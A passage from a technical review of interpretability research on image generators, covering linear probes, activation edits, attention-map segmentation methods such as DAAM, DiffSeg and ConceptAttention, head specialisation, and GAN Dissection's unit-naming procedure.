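| Object mask, denoiser (Dice) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Object mask, autoencoder (Dice) | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Depth, denoiser (error) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Depth, autoencoder (error) | 0.96 | 0.84 |

By step 15, a probe on the autoencoder finds the object fairly well, and the denoiser scores only 0.14 higher. The denoiser's lead of 0.55 over the untrained network therefore overstates what training to denoise contributes at that point. But at step 5, the denoiser's score is already close to its final value, while the autoencoder's layer is nearly useless. Probes could outline the object in some pictures as early as step 2, when TRACER found nothing in the decoded image. In a picture of a hotel room, the depth probe showed the layout at step 5, but MiDaS failed until step 11.

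The high early score shows how soon the layout of a generated picture becomes readable. It doesn't imply that the same features would segment a very noisy photograph. The score seems to conflict with Baranchuk and colleagues' finding that features near the noisy end are almost useless, since step 5 corresponds to a timestep of around 700 if the 15 steps are evenly spaced. But Baranchuk and colleagues added noise to photographs, and at that level the noise hides most of the details they wanted to label. Chen and colleagues labelled pictures that the model went on to produce. Their sampler adds no fresh noise, so the latent at step 5 and the prompt together already determine the finished picture. Their task, separating one object from its background, is also much coarser than labelling the parts of a horse.

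A stricter control is possible. The denoiser's noise estimate implies an estimate of the clean latent,

x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ ) / √ᾱ_t

which is usually blurry at high noise but may already show the main object. In the comparison, the autoencoder and TRACER worked from the noisy latent x_t instead. If they could find the object in x̂_0 at step 5, the mask would be about as easy to read from the denoiser's output as from its hidden layers.

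This study also had no nonlinear probe, so we don't know how much the linear one missed. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with that of Kim and colleagues, who used MLPs to read depth from another diffusion model, and describe their own linear encoding as simpler. But an MLP's success doesn't show that an MLP was necessary, so the two models may not differ in this respect.

### Moving an object by editing activations

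To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers tried to move objects by changing activations. For each test image, they shifted TRACER's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They did this five times per image, which gave 1,855 edits.

They then generated each image again from the same prompt and starting noise. During the first five denoising steps, they adjusted the activations at the decoder's self-attention layers until the frozen probe predicted the shifted mask. Denoising then continued from the altered activations, and TRACER labelled the finished image.

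The median Dice score between the new object mask and the shifted mask was 0.69. Without any edit the score was 0.46, because a shifted mask still partly overlaps the original object. Editing depth in the same way, at all self-attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

Let w_o and w_b be the linear probe's weights for object and background. At every location, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the activations is a multiple of w_o − w_b. Plain gradient descent would therefore edit the activations by adding a multiple of w_o − w_b where the object should appear and subtracting one where it should disappear. Chen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step in each channel separately, so their edits did not follow this direction exactly.

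The result is good evidence that the edited activations help to determine the layout, because the edit would not have moved the object if the probe had only picked up a by-product that later layers do not use. The baseline was the unedited picture, and the researchers did not report results for random edits of the same size. Such edits might well disturb a picture, but they probably could not explain the rise from 0.46 to 0.69, because they are not designed to move the object to the chosen place.

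It is less clear exactly what the edited direction encodes, because many of Stable Diffusion's pictures have a sharp object in front of a blurred background. A direction for "in focus" could give a similar probe score and perhaps a similar effect when edited.

The object mask is still easy to read at step 15, but edits late in denoising can't effectively move the object. Information can remain readable after it has stopped influencing the layout, so a probe's score alone doesn't show at which step the network uses it.

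### Linear and nonlinear extractors on GANs

For GANs, the missing comparison exists. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained linear and nonlinear segmenters on the activations of the same generators. Their linear extractor is

S = Σ_i u_i( T_i · x_i )

where x_i is the activation tensor of layer i, with c_i channels, and T_i is a matrix with one row for each of the m classes and one column for each channel. The function u_i enlarges the result to the size of the image. The sum runs over all layers except the one that outputs the image, and each pixel receives the class with the highest score in S.

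Interpolation only takes weighted averages of neighbouring cells, so enlarging before or after multiplying by T_i gives the same result. The whole extractor can therefore be written as S = T · X, where X stacks the enlarged channels of all layers. For StyleGAN2's faces, T has 15 rows and 5,568 columns.

The researchers trained each extractor on 51,200 generated images and tested it on another 10,000. Ready-made segmentation networks again provided the labels. The researchers compared the linear extractor with two nonlinear ones. One passes each layer's activations through three convolutional layers before summing the results, and the other builds the segmentation from coarse to fine layers. In the table, the first number is the linear extractor's mIoU in per cent and the second is that of the better nonlinear extractor.

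| Generator | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 65.5 / 66.5 | 33.2 / 34.3 | 51.3 / 53.0 |
| StyleGAN | 69.1 / 70.5 | 39.9 / 43.3 | 35.4 / 37.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 79.7 / 81.0 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 37.7 / 38.7 |

In seven of the nine cases, the linear extractor scores only 1.6% to 3.4% below the nonlinear one. The gap is 6.3% for StyleGAN's churches and 7.8% for its bedrooms. Part of the gap may come from the nonlinear extractor's convolutions using neighbouring locations, which the linear extractor can't do, rather than from nonlinearity. The coarse-to-fine extractor is far more flexible than the linear one but scored below it on every bedroom and church generator, so better training might have improved the nonlinear scores and widened the gap.

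The gap between the linear and nonlinear extractors also varies by class, which the averages don't show. For StyleGAN's bedrooms, the linear extractor nearly matched the better nonlinear one on beds (88.8 against 89.9) and walls (83.1 against 84.4), but scored much lower on lights (11.0 against 24.1) and fans (18.2 against 27.8). Large objects thus seem almost fully readable by a linear function, while some small ones need a nonlinear function or context from neighbouring locations.

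The linear extractor can also segment parts of objects. On StyleGAN2's faces, its IoU was 94.7 for noses, 91.0 for eyes, 87.8 for upper lips and 83.5 for eyebrows. It did much worse on earrings, with an IoU of 22.8, compared with 34.0 for the nonlinear extractor.

Because the extractor is simple, it needs few labelled images. With 8, it reached an mIoU of 68.4 on StyleGAN2's faces, 38.6 on its bedrooms and 26.3 on its churches. With 16, the scores were 70.2, 42.2 and 27.7, or 88%, 78% and 73% of the fully trained extractor's scores. These tests used images the GAN generated, so the numbers aren't comparable with the scores for diffusion features on photographs.

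Xu and Zheng also used the extractor to control the generator's output. They searched for an input z whose predicted mask matched a target mask. On bedrooms, an extractor trained on 8 images guided this search better than a full segmentation network (21.7 against 17.3 mIoU with the target), but on churches it did worse (19.6 against 23.1). Changing z alters every layer at once, so this experiment doesn't show that the generator uses the directions in T. It is weaker causal evidence than the edits to Stable Diffusion's activations.

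### Linearly separable features need not form tight clusters

A linear function can separate eyes from skin even if the activation vectors for eyes are not close together, because a class can be long and thin, or have several separate parts, and still lie entirely on one side of a plane. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether each class's vectors lie close together by averaging them and assigning every location to the class with the nearest average. On StyleGAN2's faces, this gave an mIoU of 49.6, compared with 82.7 for a trained linear classifier. StyleGAN and PGGAN showed gaps of about 27 points.

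They also tested a stricter kind of linear readability. The usual classifier picks the class with the highest score. In the stricter test, each class has its own weighted sum and cutoff, which must separate that class from everything else. This is closer to what a single unit would have to do, since a unit with a cutoff is a weighted sum with only one nonzero weight. On StyleGAN2's faces, the stricter classifier scored 81.7, almost as much as the usual one. On StyleGAN's bedrooms, the score fell from 37.3 to 30.9.

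The researchers used this property in KLiSH, a method for finding classes without labels. It starts with many small clusters and trains a linear classifier to separate each one from the rest. It then merges the cluster that is hardest to separate with the one whose predictions are most similar, and repeats. On StyleGAN2's faces, it found separate clusters for eyes, noses and both lips, and on cars it found wheels and headlights. With 26 face clusters, the best match between clusters and true classes had an mIoU of 56.3, against 52.6 for ordinary k-means. On the older PGGAN, KLiSH reached only 29.0.

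The researchers then used the KLiSH clusters to label generated faces, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the labelled faces. It scored 47.2 on real photographs, about the same as the 47.1 scored by a network whose training masks came from a linear extractor with one labelled image. The researchers still needed some labelled photographs to match the clusters to named classes.

### Many classes and parts in diffusion models

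Distinguishing dogs, chairs and bicycles is much more demanding than separating an object from its background. For U-Nets, some of the evidence on many classes comes from linear probes that Stracke and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A single linear layer could segment PASCAL VOC's 20 object classes and background from a 48 × 48 grid of activations.

In their depth experiment, a probe trained on ordinary, noisy features had an error of 0.469. The same probe, without retraining, had an error of 0.453 on CleanDIFT's noise-free features. A new probe trained on the clean features did only slightly better, at 0.444. The direction that encodes depth therefore seems to stay largely the same when the noise is removed.

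The table shows mIoU, in per cent, for linear probes of diffusion transformer features on ADE20K and VOC2012, the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Each probe combines features from several blocks.

| Diffusion transformer | VOC2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| DDT-XL | 56.9 | 29.8 |
| DDT-RFE-XL | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| LightningDiT-B | 64.3 | 30.5 |
| LightningDiT-L | 70.5 | 33.0 |

The first two rows come from *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, where DDT-RFE is the variant without residual connections in its encoder. The other two come from *Conditioning Residuals for Diffusion Models via Representation Feedback* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Feeding a summary of LightningDiT-L's features back into its later layers during training raised the scores slightly further, to 71.3 and 33.8. For comparison, the paper lists 66.4 and 31.8 for the original DINO. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) reports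 similar results from a single block of another diffusion transformer, with 57.2 on VOC2012 for the standard model and 60.8 for an improved one.

Some of these probes normalise the activations at each location before the linear layer, which includes dividing them by their standard deviation. This division isn't linear, but it scales all the class scores at a location by the same factor, apart from each class's constant term, so it should rarely change which class scores highest.

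LightningDiT scores highest, and Xiang and colleagues trained these versions without class labels. However, the models work in the latent space of VA-VAE, an autoencoder trained to align its latents with the features of a pretrained vision model, so some of the readable information may come from the autoencoder. For classifying whole images, a linear probe was right 40.0% of the time on the clean latents and 70.2% of the time on LightningDiT-L's features, so the denoiser clearly adds a lot. The researchers did not make this comparison for segmentation.

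The DDT models are cleaner evidence in this respect because they use a standard Stable Diffusion autoencoder, and the researchers left out the step in DDT's original training that aligns its features with a pretrained encoder. DDT did train with a class label for each image, which may help the model learn what kinds of object exist but doesn't give their location. This study also lacked an untrained-network control for segmentation.

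The same experiments show how much a linear probe's score can depend on architecture. One version of DDT-L has 20 encoder blocks and 4 decoder blocks, and another has 12 of each. They produce images of about the same quality, with FID scores of 8.98 and 8.82 (lower is better), but a linear probe on the best encoder block scored 50.5 on VOC2012 for the first version and only 39.0 for the second. Some of the information may have moved into the decoder, which the probes did not cover. A third version, also with 12 blocks of each kind, scored 57.0 after the residual connections were removed from the encoder and some other changes were made to make this work.

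There is much less evidence for parts. Linear probes for object parts in diffusion models are hard to find, because studies using detailed part labels, such as those in Horse-21, have mostly used MLPs or larger networks. Matching tests provide some indirect evidence. In these tests, a program uses feature similarity to find the same point, such as an animal's ear, in two photographs. Using DDT-RFE-XL's features, the program located 39.9% of such points correctly without training for the task. This suggests that part information is fairly easy to access, but matching by similarity doesn't test whether a linear boundary can separate one class from the others. A direct test would be to train one linear layer on the 8,448 numbers per pixel that Baranchuk and colleagues used, and compare it with their MLPs.

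Segmentations can thus be read out linearly from both GANs and diffusion models, though researchers have tested different aspects of this. The evidence for GANs includes a direct comparison with nonlinear extractors and good support for parts of faces. The evidence for diffusion models includes controls with an untrained network and the autoencoder, an intervention, and probes with up to 150 classes, but nothing comparable for parts. The scores can't be used to rank the two families, because the GAN studies segment generated images of one kind of scene, while most of the diffusion studies segment varied photographs.

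Even a fair comparison of linear probes wouldn't show which family has more meaningful units, because a probe can spread its weight over thousands of channels, as in the example of the bed, window and lamp. A more informative test would force most of the probe's weights to zero and measure how many channels each class needs to keep its IoU from dropping.

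## Getting masks from attention maps without training a segmenter

The probes and MLPs described so far all learn from labelled pixels. Researchers can get masks without this training by using the attention maps that a diffusion model already computes for each word of the prompt (cross-attention) and each image location (self-attention). They only have to combine the maps and choose a cutoff or a rule for grouping locations.

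### From a word to a mask

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced the standard way of doing this with cross-attention. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), has four steps:

1. Generate an image from a prompt that contains the word, and save the word's cross-attention map from every head of every layer at every denoising step.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by smooth interpolation.
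3. Add up all the enlarged maps.
4. Switch on every pixel whose sum is at least a fraction τ of the largest sum in the image.

In symbols, for word k at pixel (x, y),

D_k(x, y) = Σ_{i,j,ℓ} F̃_{i,j,ℓ,k}(x, y)

mask_k(x, y) = 1 if D_k(x, y) ≥ τ · max D_k, and 0 otherwise

where F̃ is an enlarged map and the sum runs over layers i, steps j and heads ℓ. The first version of Stable Diffusion has 128 cross-attention heads, so 50 denoising steps produce 6,400 maps for each word.

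For a small example, suppose the word is "cat" and there are only two maps, one with a 2 × 2 grid and one with a 4 × 4 grid. The coarse map has the value 0.4 at the top left, 0.2 at the bottom left and 0.1 in both cells on the right. Copying each of these values into a 2 × 2 block and adding the fine map might give these sums, with the cells that the cat really covers marked:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
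|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 (cat) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.8 (cat) | 1.0 (cat) | 0.4 (cat) | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 0.5 (cat) | 0.7 (cat) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The largest sum is 1.0, so τ = 0.4 gives a mask of seven cells, including all six cat cells. Its IoU is 6/7, or 0.86. The seventh cell, at the top left, is an error from the coarse map, which contributes 0.4 there, while the fine map contributes 0.1. Coarse layers blur outlines in this way. With τ = 0.5 the mask loses the cat cell in column 3 and the IoU falls to 0.71. With τ = 0.3 it gains a cell below the cat, and the IoU is 0.75.

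Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half were generated from real photo captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped, which produced unlikely scenes. Two annotators traced the objects by hand. For the 80 object classes of the COCO dataset, DAAM reached an mIoU of 64.8 on the ordinary scenes and 60.8 on the unlikely ones. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 20, and STEGO, a segmenter trained without labels, scored 35.8 on the ordinary scenes. DAAM had the advantage of access to the words in the prompt. Mask2Former, which was trained on human-made masks of the same classes, scored 84.0.

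### Words that leak into their neighbours

The maps of two nouns often overlap, especially when the nouns are closely related. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra". The average IoU between the two nouns' masks was 46.7% when the nouns belonged to the same category, such as wild animals, and 22.9% otherwise. Images contained both objects more than 70% of the time when the masks overlapped little, but 36% of the time or less when they overlapped heavily. If the model draws only one animal, both words' maps may cover it, so some of the overlap comes from the image rather than from how DAAM reads the maps.

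Attention maps for adjectives spread further than those for nouns. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the scene. When the adjective was changed to "wooden" with the layout held fixed, the shed changed along with the shovel. Such a map is a poor mask for the shovel, but it may correctly show where the word influenced the picture.

A different problem arises when each pixel must be assigned to one of several words. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) ran DAAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC and gave each pixel to the word with the highest value. The mIoU was only 5.9, yet DAAM scored 75.7 on mean average precision, which measures how well a word's map ranks its own pixels above the rest. The individual maps were reasonably good, but their values were not comparable between words. For example, if "dog" has weights between 0.1 and 0.3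 and "sofa" has weights between 0.3 and 0.5, every pixel is labelled "sofa", including those on the dog.

### From similar locations to regions

Self-attention avoids this competition because it involves no words. Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment*, noticed that two locations on the same object tend to have similar self-attention maps. Their method, DiffSeg, uses this to divide a photograph into regions:

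1. Run Stable Diffusion 1.4 once on the photograph with an empty prompt and the timestep set to 300. Keep the maps from all 16 self-attention layers, averaged over the heads.
2. Enlarge the maps to 64 × 64 and average across layers, with more weight on the finer ones. Each of the 4,096 locations now has one map, whose values add up to 1.
3. Choose 256 evenly spaced locations. Replace the map of each with the average of all maps that lie within a distance τ of it.
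4. Merge these 256 maps with one another by the same rule, in two more rounds. Each remaining map is a proposed region.
5. Enlarge the remaining maps to the size of the image and give each pixel to the map with the highest value there.

Because each map is a probability distribution, the distance between maps P and Q can be the average of the two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

D(P, Q) = ½ [ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) ], with KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

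In an image with four locations, two on a dog and two on grass, the dog locations might have the maps (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.05), and one of the grass locations might have (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45). The dog maps are about 0.02 apart, while the first dog map and the grass map are 1.76 apart. With τ = 1.1, the value used for COCO images, the dog maps merge and the grass map stays separate.

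DiffSeg scored an mIoU of 43.6 on COCO-Stuff-27, which groups everyday objects and materials into 27 classes. The best earlier method that needed no training on the dataset scored 26.3. K-means clustering of the same self-attention maps reached 34.7 at best, even when given the correct number of regions in each image, so DiffSeg's merging rule accounts for a good part of its score.

These scores measure only outlines. DiffSeg's regions have no names, so Tian and colleagues had a program match each predicted region to a true one before scoring. To add names, they had another model write a caption for the photograph, computed cross-attention maps for the caption's nouns, and gave each region the noun with the most attention inside it. An object missing from the caption can't get its own name.

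Small objects are harder to segment. On Cityscapes, which includes light poles and traffic signs, DiffSeg scored 21.2 with input images 512 pixels wide and 15.2 with images 320 pixels wide. A distant sign may cover less than one cell of the finest attention maps, which are 64 × 64. DiffSeg can also merge similar objects that are close together, as it did with two people in one of the paper's examples.

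Later methods changed the grouping rule or went back to using words. DiffCut builds a graph of similar locations from diffusion features and splits it into segments. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports scores on PASCAL VOC of 62.0 for DiffCut and 49.8 for DiffSeg. iSeg starts from a word's cross-attention map and uses self-attention to spread the scores to similar locations, which fills gaps and keeps the word as the label. *FA-Seg* (2025) is designed for speed and produces maps for all candidate classes in a single run.

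### Comparing concept vectors with attention outputs

Newer image generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are multimodal diffusion transformers. Their layers run a single attention operation over image locations and prompt tokens together, instead of separate cross-attention and self-attention. One can still extract the attention weights between a word and each image location, but only for words in the prompt, and adding a word changes the image.

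Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, got around this by sending extra words through the network without letting them affect the image. The user lists some concepts, such as "cat" and "sky". A text encoder turns each into a vector, and every layer processes these vectors with the weights it already has for prompt tokens. This gives each concept a query q_c, a key k_c and a value v_c. The layer's output for the concepts is

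o_c = softmax( q_c k_xcᵀ ) v_xc

where k_xc and v_xc stack the keys and values of all image locations and all concepts. Each concept can therefore take in information from the image and from the other concepts. The image locations ignore the concepts, and their own outputs o_x stay exactly as they were. Each concept vector then goes through the rest of the layer as a prompt token would and enters the next one.

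The map is a comparison of the two kinds of output:

φ = softmax( o_x o_cᵀ )

The method takes the dot product of each location's output vector with each concept's output vector and applies a softmax across the concepts. It then averages the resulting maps over the last 10 of FLUX's 18 multimodal layers.

Helbling and colleagues tested three kinds of vector in the same model on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object.

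| Vectors compared | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 71.0 |
| Queries and keys (cross-attention) | 59.9 |
| Values | 29.7 |

The experiment doesn't directly test why the outputs work better, but a plausible explanation is that they contain the information passed between words and locations, while queries and keys only determine how much is passed. The output at a location on the cat averages values from the locations it attends to, many of them probably on the same cat, and averaging reduces noise. The output for the concept "cat" also includes values from the parts of the image that match it, so it describes the cat in this photograph and not just cats in general.

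The other results fit this account. The values alone give poor maps, even though the outputs are just weighted averages of values, so the averaging seems to matter. The score fell from 71.0 to 34.9 when Helbling and colleagues stopped the concepts from attending to the image, but only to 62.0 when they stopped the concepts from attending to one another. They suggest that attention between concepts pushes the concept vectors apart and makes them less redundant.

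The advantage was larger for photographs with several kinds of object. On PASCAL VOC, ConceptAttention scored 51.4, FLUX's own cross-attention 27.0 and DAAM on SDXL 11.0. DAAM's low score may partly reflect its older model, but ConceptAttention and cross-attention both used FLUX, so a difference in model does not explain the gap between them. The maps were most accurate around timestep 500, where FLUX weights the image and the noise equally. Earlier diffusion features also worked better with a noisy input than a clean one.

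### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

*Seg4Diff* found that a single layer can be enough to get masks. In Stable Diffusion 3, the attention weights from image locations to words give the best masks in layer 9, without any refinement. The model also depends on this layer to follow the prompt. When the researchers blurred these weights in layer 9 during generation, the images no longer matched their prompts, while blurring them in other layers did much less damage.

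The same layer also separates regions when the prompt is empty and the text input consists almost entirely of padding tokens, which only fill unused space. Different padding tokens had high weights on different objects or parts. Merging their maps gave an mIoU of 44.9 on ADE20K, higher than DiffSeg (37.7) and DiffCut (42.4).

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the maps lose much of what the model contains because each location is judged in isolation. The typical results are objects with hollow interiors and labels that bleed across edges. MAVISEG makes three changes to an existing method's scores. It averages them over three noise levels. It also compares each location with examples of the concept, which it collects from 300 unlabelled images. Finally, it links every location to the 60 with the most similar features and repeats

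F ← α P F + (1 − α) S

where S holds the original scores, P holds the strengths of the links and α is 0.9. Confident locations thus pass their scores to similar ones, wherever these are in the image. The table shows mIoU in per cent. DiffSegmenter is an older method that combines cross-attention and self-attention, and TextSpan reads maps from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

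| Method | Model | VOC | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Stuff-27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | CLIP | 43.4 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 5.9 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| DiffSegmenter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.4 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 26.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 52.7 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 30.8 |
| ConceptAttention + MAVISEG | FLUX | 57.4 | 24.6 | 23.1 | 35.7 |
| Seg4Diff | Stable Diffusion 3 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
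| Seg4Diff + MAVISEG | Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.2 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 33.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from linking similar locations, which alone raised ConceptAttention's score on VOC from 52.7 to 56.4. Using the collected examples alone lowered the score slightly. This supports the claim by Chakraborty and colleagues that the features contain more information about the objects than the simpler maps recover. Cityscapes remains difficult for every method.

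Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Seg4Diff* reports 89.2 for its own method on VOC, while the table lists 46.7 for the same method. The two papers agree to within a point on ADE20K and Cityscapes. The VOC scores probably differ because *Seg4Diff* leaves the background out of its test, and background takes up much of a typical VOC photograph. Apparently, these maps can separate a dog from a sofa much more easily than from the unlabelled background.

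### What a good mask shows about single channels

A cross-attention map takes its label from a word in the prompt. In dissection, the procedure for naming units, researchers instead start from one channel's map and look for the concept that fits it. A good attention mask for "cat" shows that the vectors at certain locations match the vector for that word. The match depends on all the channels in these vectors together, and there are many of them.

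As with a layer's activations in general, changing the axes can change what each channel responds to without changing the attention map. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 1), and the vector is (1, 1) at a location on the cat and (1, −1) at a location on the sofa. The dot products are 2 for the cat and 0 for the sofa, so the map separates them perfectly, even though channel 1 is equally active in both places. If we rotate all three vectors by 45 degrees, the concept and the cat become (√2, 0) and the sofa becomes (0, −√2). The dot products are still 2 and 0, but channel 1 is now active only on the cat. The same holds for any rotation matrix R, because (QR)(KR)ᵀ = QKᵀ, so we can't tell from the map whether any channel tracks the cat.

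The masks provide some evidence about whether the information is linearly readable, because a dot product with a concept vector is a weighted sum of channels. The weights come from a word rather than from labelled pixels. However, ConceptAttention computes new weights for every image, since its concept vectors incorporate information from that image. A linear probe has to use the same weights for all images, which is a harder test.

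### Whether attention heads specialise

Attention heads are a better place than attention maps to look for specialised components. Each head applies its own softmax, so mixing channels from different heads changes the maps.

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns. While the model generated 2,100 images, they gave each head one word for every concept and recorded which word had the highest average weight. A head's relevance to a concept is the number of times that concept's word ranked highest.

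To test these scores, the researchers disrupted the heads one after another by multiplying their attention maps for the prompt's words by −2. In one image of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they disrupted the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started from the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had disrupted 71. Such a drastic change could damage any picture, but it was the same in both orders, so the difference is good evidence that the heads have different roles.

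The scores can also improve masks. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) applied DAAM to 100 generated pictures of animals but added up only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. With τ = 0.4, this raised the mIoU from ordinary DAAM's 75.4 to 77.7. The gain is small, and they chose the number of heads on the same kind of images. Using 20 heads scored 70.0 and using 40 scored 74.1, both worse than ordinary DAAM. The 30 least relevant heads still reached 61.7, so information about the animal's location isn't confined to a few heads.

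In one of their examples, the attention maps separate two meanings of "mouse". For a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map of "mouse" from the attention heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the map from the heads most relevant to electronics highlighted only the device.

Heads may also specialise in parts. *Seg4Diff* shows that for the word "bear" in layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3, some heads have their highest weights on the ears and others on the legs, while the average over all heads covers the whole animal. *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection* (2025) reports that particular heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 control structure, style or texture.

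The self-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 look much more alike. Tian and colleagues measured an average KL distance of 0.46 between heads in the same layer, well below the 1.1 threshold at which DiffSeg treats two maps as belonging to different regions. They could therefore average over the heads without losing much.

Even a specialised head is much larger than a unit. In the narrowest levels of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each layer has 320 channels split among 8 heads, or 40 channels per head. Heads elsewhere in the network have more. The concepts in the 2024 study are also broad categories, and the best masks for animals used about 30 heads. Even if one head responded only to animals, there might be no single channel in it that did.

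## Naming single units with segmentation masks: the procedure developed on GANs

A direct way to test whether a single channel tracks an object is to use it as a segmenter and score the result. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for image classifiers. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and measured how well each channel's map overlapped with each concept.

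Images generated by a GAN have no human labels, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to label them in *GAN Dissection*.

### From a unit's map to a name

The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate images from random vectors z, and save the activation tensor r of one layer for each image.
2. Run the segmentation network on every image. It recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.
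3. Enlarge one unit's map to the size of the image.
4. For each concept, choose the cutoff at which the unit's on-off mask carries the most information about where the concept is.
5. Compute the IoU between the unit's masks and the concept's masks over a sample of 1,000 images.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU.

To find units that specialise in parts, the researchers also split each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a further concept.

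For unit u and concept c, the score is

IoU_{u,c} = E_z |(r_u↑ > t_{u,c}) ∧ s_c(x)| / E_z |(r_u↑ > t_{u,c}) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here r_u↑ is the enlarged map, t_{u,c} is the cutoff, s_c(x) is the concept's mask in the generated image x, and E_z is the average over random images. The formula averages the two areas before dividing, so a unit that is active in images without the concept gets a lower score.

The cutoff is

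t_{u,c} = argmax_t I(r_u↑ > t; s_c(x)) / H(r_u↑ > t, s_c(x))

The mutual information I measures how much knowing whether the unit is on at a pixel reduces our uncertainty about whether the pixel belongs to the concept. The joint entropy H measures the total uncertainty about both. The ratio I/H is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers chose the cutoff on separate images so that the choice would not inflate the IoU.

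For example, suppose sofas cover 20 of every 100 pixels, and a unit behaves as follows at three cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Pixels on | Sofa pixels among them | I (bits) | I / H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 20 | 14 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The low and middle cutoffs give almost the same mutual information. But the low cutoff also includes 30 pixels outside the sofas, which raises the joint entropy, so the middle cutoff has the higher ratio.

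### What the units matched

Bau and colleagues applied the procedure to Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene. In a dining-room generator, one unit in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit didn't just correspond to one pattern of pixels. In a living-room generator, a unit in layer 4 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

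In the same layers as these two units, 31 of 512 units matched tables or their parts and 65 of 512 matched sofas, so a generator of this kind doesn't have just one channel for each object.

The units' names matched the kind of scene each GAN generated. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

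For these counts, a unit matched a concept if its IoU was above 0.05 and its mask was right about more than 75% of pixels. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, gives the numbers for four layers of the living-room generator:

| Layer | Units | Object units | Part units | Material units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 |
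| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 |

The only matches in layer 1 are two units for the top half of the ceiling. Objects and parts are common in layers 4 to 7. Materials make up only 4% of the matches in layer 4 but 29% in layer 10, and Bau and colleagues describe the later layers as dominated by local patterns such as materials, edges and colours. The number of object units declines partly because the later layers have fewer units overall. Layer 7 has fewer object units than layer 4, but they make up a larger share of the layer, 23% compared with 17%. In layer 10 the share is 15%.

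In layer 4, all 28 part concepts are halves of bounding boxes, such as the top of a sofa or the left of a window. A unit that covers the top half of a sofa is much weaker evidence that the network has a concept of parts than a unit that outlines an armrest.

### Three versions of one generator

Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms. One was a baseline. Another gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ from one another, which discourages the generator from producing similar images again and again. The last kept this change and also normalised the generator's activations at each location. Bau's thesis gives the counts for layer 4, which has 512 units:

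| Version | Matched units | Object | Part | Material | Best bed unit (IoU) | Best window unit (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 167 | 74 | 84 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| + batch statistics | 189 | 55 | 128 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| + normalisation | 226 | 82 | 128 | 16 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Batch statistics raised the number of different concepts from 24 to 34. Normalisation then raised the number of matched units by 19%. The images also became more realistic with each change. Bau and colleagues concluded that the number of interpretable units rises with the quality of the model.

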